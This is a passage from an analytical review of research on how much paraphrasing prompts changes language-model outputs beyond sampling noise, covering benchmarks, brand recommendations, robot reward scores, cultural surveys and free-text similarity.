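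Results from *Brittlebench* suggest that paraphrasing has a small effect on average accuracy. *Brittlebench* used GPT-4o to rewrite the questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, in three ways. For each model and benchmark, it recorded the drop from the original score to the lowest score among the three rewrites. Averaged over the benchmarks, the drop was between 0 and 1.2 points for seven of the eight models.

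Taking the worst of three scores makes even these figures slightly too high. If paraphrasing had no effect and every benchmark had 200 questions with $\bar v=1/6$, noise alone would produce an average drop of about 2.4 points. The benchmarks vary in size and MMLU is far larger than that, so the real noise is lower, but it could account for much of a one-point drop. The eighth model, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, lost 5.7 points, which is more than noise is likely to produce, but one run per condition is not enough to tell how much of the drop is due to wording.

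### Lists of recommended brands

Jack and colleagues directly measured how much answers vary when the same question is repeated. They asked models from OpenAI and Anthropic, with web search switched on, to recommend products and services, and compared the lists of recommended brands. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of brands that appear in both lists divided by the number that appear in either. Two other models extracted the brands from each reply, and a brand counted only if both identified it as recommended.

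The baseline experiment ran 50 prompts 30 times each on four combinations of model and reasoning effort. Lists from two runs of the same prompt overlapped by 50% to 61% on average, depending on the combination. A separate experiment used about 20 base prompts with about five variants of each, and ran every variant 20 times on three of the combinations. Lists from cosmetic rewordings, such as "best CRM" and "top CRM" (software for managing customer records), overlapped by 29% (95% interval 22% to 36%). Lists from variants that added a region or a more specific need overlapped by 14%.

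The 14% overlap is weak evidence about paraphrasing because it comes from prompts that change the request. A buyer who asks for the best CRM in Germany, or for a startup with under 50 people, wants a different list from someone who asks only for the best CRM. Jack and colleagues classify these variants separately as "constraint-adding", but their abstract still describes an overlap of 14% to 29% between paraphrases of the same intent.

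The 29% is much better evidence, but its baseline comes from other prompts and has no confidence interval. If the 20 base prompts happened to produce less stable lists than the 50 baseline prompts, part of the gap would be due to that difference between prompts. The difference is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because reruns of the 20 prompts would then have to overlap by little more than a third, compared with half or more for the other 50. Jack and colleagues already ran each variant 20 times, so they could settle the question by using the overlap among runs of the same variant as the baseline.

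The second weakness is that some cosmetic variants may change the length of the list. "What are the best CRMs?" calls for several names, while "recommend a CRM" calls for one. A list with one brand and a list with five can overlap by at most 20%, even if the model always lists the same brand first. An analyst could check this by comparing only the first brand in each reply.

Jack and colleagues also describe rewording as worse than switching providers, because the same prompt sent to the two companies' models gave an overlap of 33%. The interval for cosmetic rewordings includes 33%, so their data don't establish that rewording is worse.

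*Generative Engine Optimization* (2025) uses the same index but reaches a nearly opposite conclusion. It reports that rewording mainly changes the format and the cited articles, not the core recommendations. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because this one mainly compares rewording with translating the prompts, which had a much larger effect on the brands. Rewording can have a smaller effect than translation and still exceed sampling noise.

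### Scores for robot behaviour

The clearest numerical case is *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), which tests models that score a robot's progress from 1 to 5, given images of the robot at work and a description of its goal. The images stay the same while the description changes, for example from "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" to "After picking radish, place in pink bowl". Three other models checked every paraphrase, and the researchers discarded it if any of them flagged a difference in meaning. On a sample of 210, this filter caught 24 of the 25 paraphrases that human annotators had rejected.

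The main experiments call the model once for each description. To measure the noise, Jeung and colleagues sent each of 300 pairs of robot recording and description to the same model ten times, with unchanged settings.

| Model | Standard deviation across paraphrases | Standard deviation across repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
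| RoboReward-8B | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Average of all seven models | 0.52 | 0.09 |

Each paraphrase got only one call, so the figures for paraphrases include sampling noise. Subtracting the noise variance lowers the standard deviation only from 0.52 to about 0.51 (0.52² − 0.09² ≈ 0.51²). Noise accounts for roughly 3% of the variance across paraphrases. Jeung and colleagues give no intervals for these figures, but all seven models show a large gap in the same direction.

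Their headline measure, the score crossing rate, is harder to interpret. It is the share of robot recordings that get a failing score (1 or 2) under at least one description and a passing score (4 or 5) under at least one other. Like the gap between best and worst, it grows with the number of wordings tried. For one large Qwen model, it rose from 14% with three paraphrases to 21% with seven. More calls also give sampling noise more chances to produce a crossing. If a recording has a 5% chance of a passing score on each call and otherwise fails, nine calls with identical wording will produce a crossing 37% of the time.

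Jeung and colleagues didn't count crossings among the repeated calls, but the standard deviations set a limit. Ten scores that include both a 2 and a 4 have a standard deviation of at least about 0.45. If the average is 0.14, as for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, at most about 30% of the repeated sets can contain a crossing. Its crossing rates across paraphrases were 48% to 61%, depending on the type of rewording, so wording must cause many of them. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the limit is about 13% and the observed rates were 5%, 14% and 16%, so this check can't exclude noise as the main cause. (The true share is probably far below the limit, because most variation between repeats will be between neighbouring scores.)

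A smaller flaw is that the models ran at different temperatures. RoboReward-8B, which was trained specifically to grade robots, ran at temperature 0, while GPT-5.1 and Claude ran at temperature 1. That gave RoboReward-8B an advantage on any measure that includes sampling noise. Its standard deviation across paraphrases is still the smallest after the noise is subtracted from the others, so wording does seem to affect it less.

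### Shares of variance

Some studies report how much of the variation in answers is due to the prompt. *Brittlebench* attributes about half of the variance in correctness to changes in the prompt for most open models, and more than a quarter for commercial ones. These shares are upper bounds because the researchers ran each condition once.

The bound can be very loose. Suppose wording has no effect and the chances of a right answer are again spread evenly between 0 and 1. The total variance of the results is then 1/4, and sampling noise contributes 1/6, or two thirds of the total. With many prompt variants, the method would attribute about that share to the prompt. In a milder case, where a model is right 80% of the time and its repeated answers disagree on 10% of questions, noise alone would produce a prompt share of about 31%.

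How loose the bound is depends on how the models choose their answers. Claude Opus 4.5 ran at temperature 0, so sampling noise probably explains little of its share. The shares also combine paraphrases with typos, deleted words and stray quotation marks. The worst word-level change, such as typos, lowered the models' scores by an average of 6.5 to 9.4 points, far more than paraphrases did for most of them. An estimate that half the variance comes from the prompt therefore doesn't apply to paraphrasing alone, even as an upper bound.

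*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* separates sampling noise from the effect of the prompt. The study sampled each of 12 models 100 times with each of ten prompts asking for unusual uses of a plastic bottle. It attributes 36% of the variance in originality to the prompt, but only one of the ten prompts is a plain rewording of the baseline. Five others use different strategies, such as giving an example or telling the model that it is the most creative person on the planet. The remaining three add a format rule, reorder the information or insert spelling errors.

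Three of the strategies increased originality. All four minor variations, including the rewording, had about the same originality as the baseline. The researchers don't set an equivalence margin for this comparison, although 1,200 samples per prompt would probably support a precise equivalence test. One minor variation, however, a format rule that banned titles and colons, led models to produce fewer ideas and repeat one another's more often.

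A share of variance also depends on which prompts the researchers choose. If they replaced the five strategies with five more rewordings, the 36% would probably fall to a small fraction, even with the same models.

### Cultural surveys

Researchers sometimes give language models questions from international values surveys and place the answers on a map of national cultures. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tested how stable these positions are by asking twelve models ten questions on subjects such as happiness, religion and abortion. They measured noise by keeping one system prompt (the standing instruction that precedes a question) and changing the random seed ten times. They measured sensitivity to wording with 30 system prompts, which combined three tones with ten descriptions of the person answering.

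Dividing the sum of the two standard deviations by the spread of average answers between models gives a ratio for each model and question. This ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 cases, which is a reason to distrust small differences between models on the map. It doesn't show whether wording matters more than noise, because it adds the two together.

Comparing the two standard deviations wouldn't be fair either. For the open models, the researchers measured sampling noise at temperature 1 and the effect of wording at temperature 0. Suppose a model is choosing between 7 and 8 on a ten-point scale. At temperature 0, a rewording that lowers the probability of 7 from 51% to 49% changes the answer by a whole point, while one that lowers it from 90% to 51% leaves the answer unchanged. The mismatch can therefore exaggerate the effect of wording or hide it. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the noise estimate is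 zero on every question because Nguyen and Ahmad used deterministic settings when measuring noise, which they acknowledge understates its real sampling noise.

When asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, Claude gave a different answer under 25 of 29 system prompts than under a single reference prompt. This "flip rate" of 86% could arise either because the answers were scattered or because the reference answer was unusual and most of the others agreed. The answers had a standard deviation of 1.2 on a scale from 1 to 10, which suggests a more modest spread than the flip rate does.

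The effect of tone on some open models is more convincing. Changing the tone moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.4 units on the map, comparable to the distance between countries, but moved one Qwen model by only 0.1. The models answered at temperature 0, so random draws can't explain the shift. However, the survey questions stayed the same, and a combative instruction to answer decisively is not a paraphrase of a neutral one, so the shift shows sensitivity to tone rather than to paraphrasing.

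### Similarity of free-text answers

*Artificial Hivemind* reports a similarity of 0.821 between answers to the same prompt and 0.781 across paraphrases. The same-prompt figure is the right kind of baseline, but it covers only the original prompts, so paraphrases that simply made the answers more varied would also widen the gap.

The size of the gap is hard to judge without knowing how similar answers to unrelated prompts are. If unrelated answers scored 0.10, paraphrasing would have removed about 6% of the similarity that comes from sharing a prompt (0.04 out of 0.72). If they scored 0.70, it would have removed a third. Embedding models often give unrelated texts a score well above zero, so 0.781 can't be read as 78% agreement.

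The uncertainty depends mainly on the 30 original prompts, not on the thousands of answers. If the gap varied between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.05, the standard error of its average would be about 0.009, and an average gap of 0.04 would be clear evidence of an effect. With a standard deviation of 0.15, the standard error would be about 0.027, and the same gap would be consistent with zero.

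### Results by task and metric

| Task and metric | Same wording | Changed wording | Effect beyond sampling noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot progress, standard deviation of scores from 1 to 5 | 0.09 | 0.52 | Clear and large |
| Robot progress, share of recordings with contradictory verdicts | Not measured | 5% to 61% in general-purpose models | Clear for the least stable models, uncertain for the most stable |
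| Brand recommendations, overlap of lists | 50% to 61% | 29% | Very probable, but the size is uncertain |
| MMLU accuracy, new sentence structure | Nearly deterministic | 1.6 points lower | Clear but small |
| MMLU accuracy, synonyms | Nearly deterministic | 7.7 points lower | Clear, but partly due to changed terms |
| Six multiple-choice benchmarks, drop with the worst of three paraphrases | One run | 0 to 1.2 points for seven of eight models | Small at most for those seven |
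| Originality of ideas | 100 repeats per prompt | A plain rewording scores about the same as the baseline | None visible, but no equivalence test |
| Free-text similarity | 0.821 | 0.781 | Probable, but the size is hard to interpret |
| Cultural surveys, variation in answers | Mostly at another temperature | 30 changes of tone and persona | The design can't tell for paraphrases |

The rows have no common unit, so they cannot be meaningfully averaged into one percentage, but they suggest why the reported effects differ so much. The largest effects are on individual outputs (a score for one robot or a list for one buyer), where any change counts. Average accuracy over thousands of questions changes much less, partly because a rewording that helps on some questions hurts on others. A model's benchmark accuracy can therefore barely drop even when many users would get a different answer by rephrasing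 their question.

The effect can also differ between tasks when the models and metric stay the same, as it did for Bellibatlu and colleagues' 25 model judges.

For several of the uncertain rows, the missing measurement would take little work. For *Brittlebench*, running each unmodified benchmark a second time would show how often answers change without any rewording. For Jack and colleagues, the measurement would require no new model calls.
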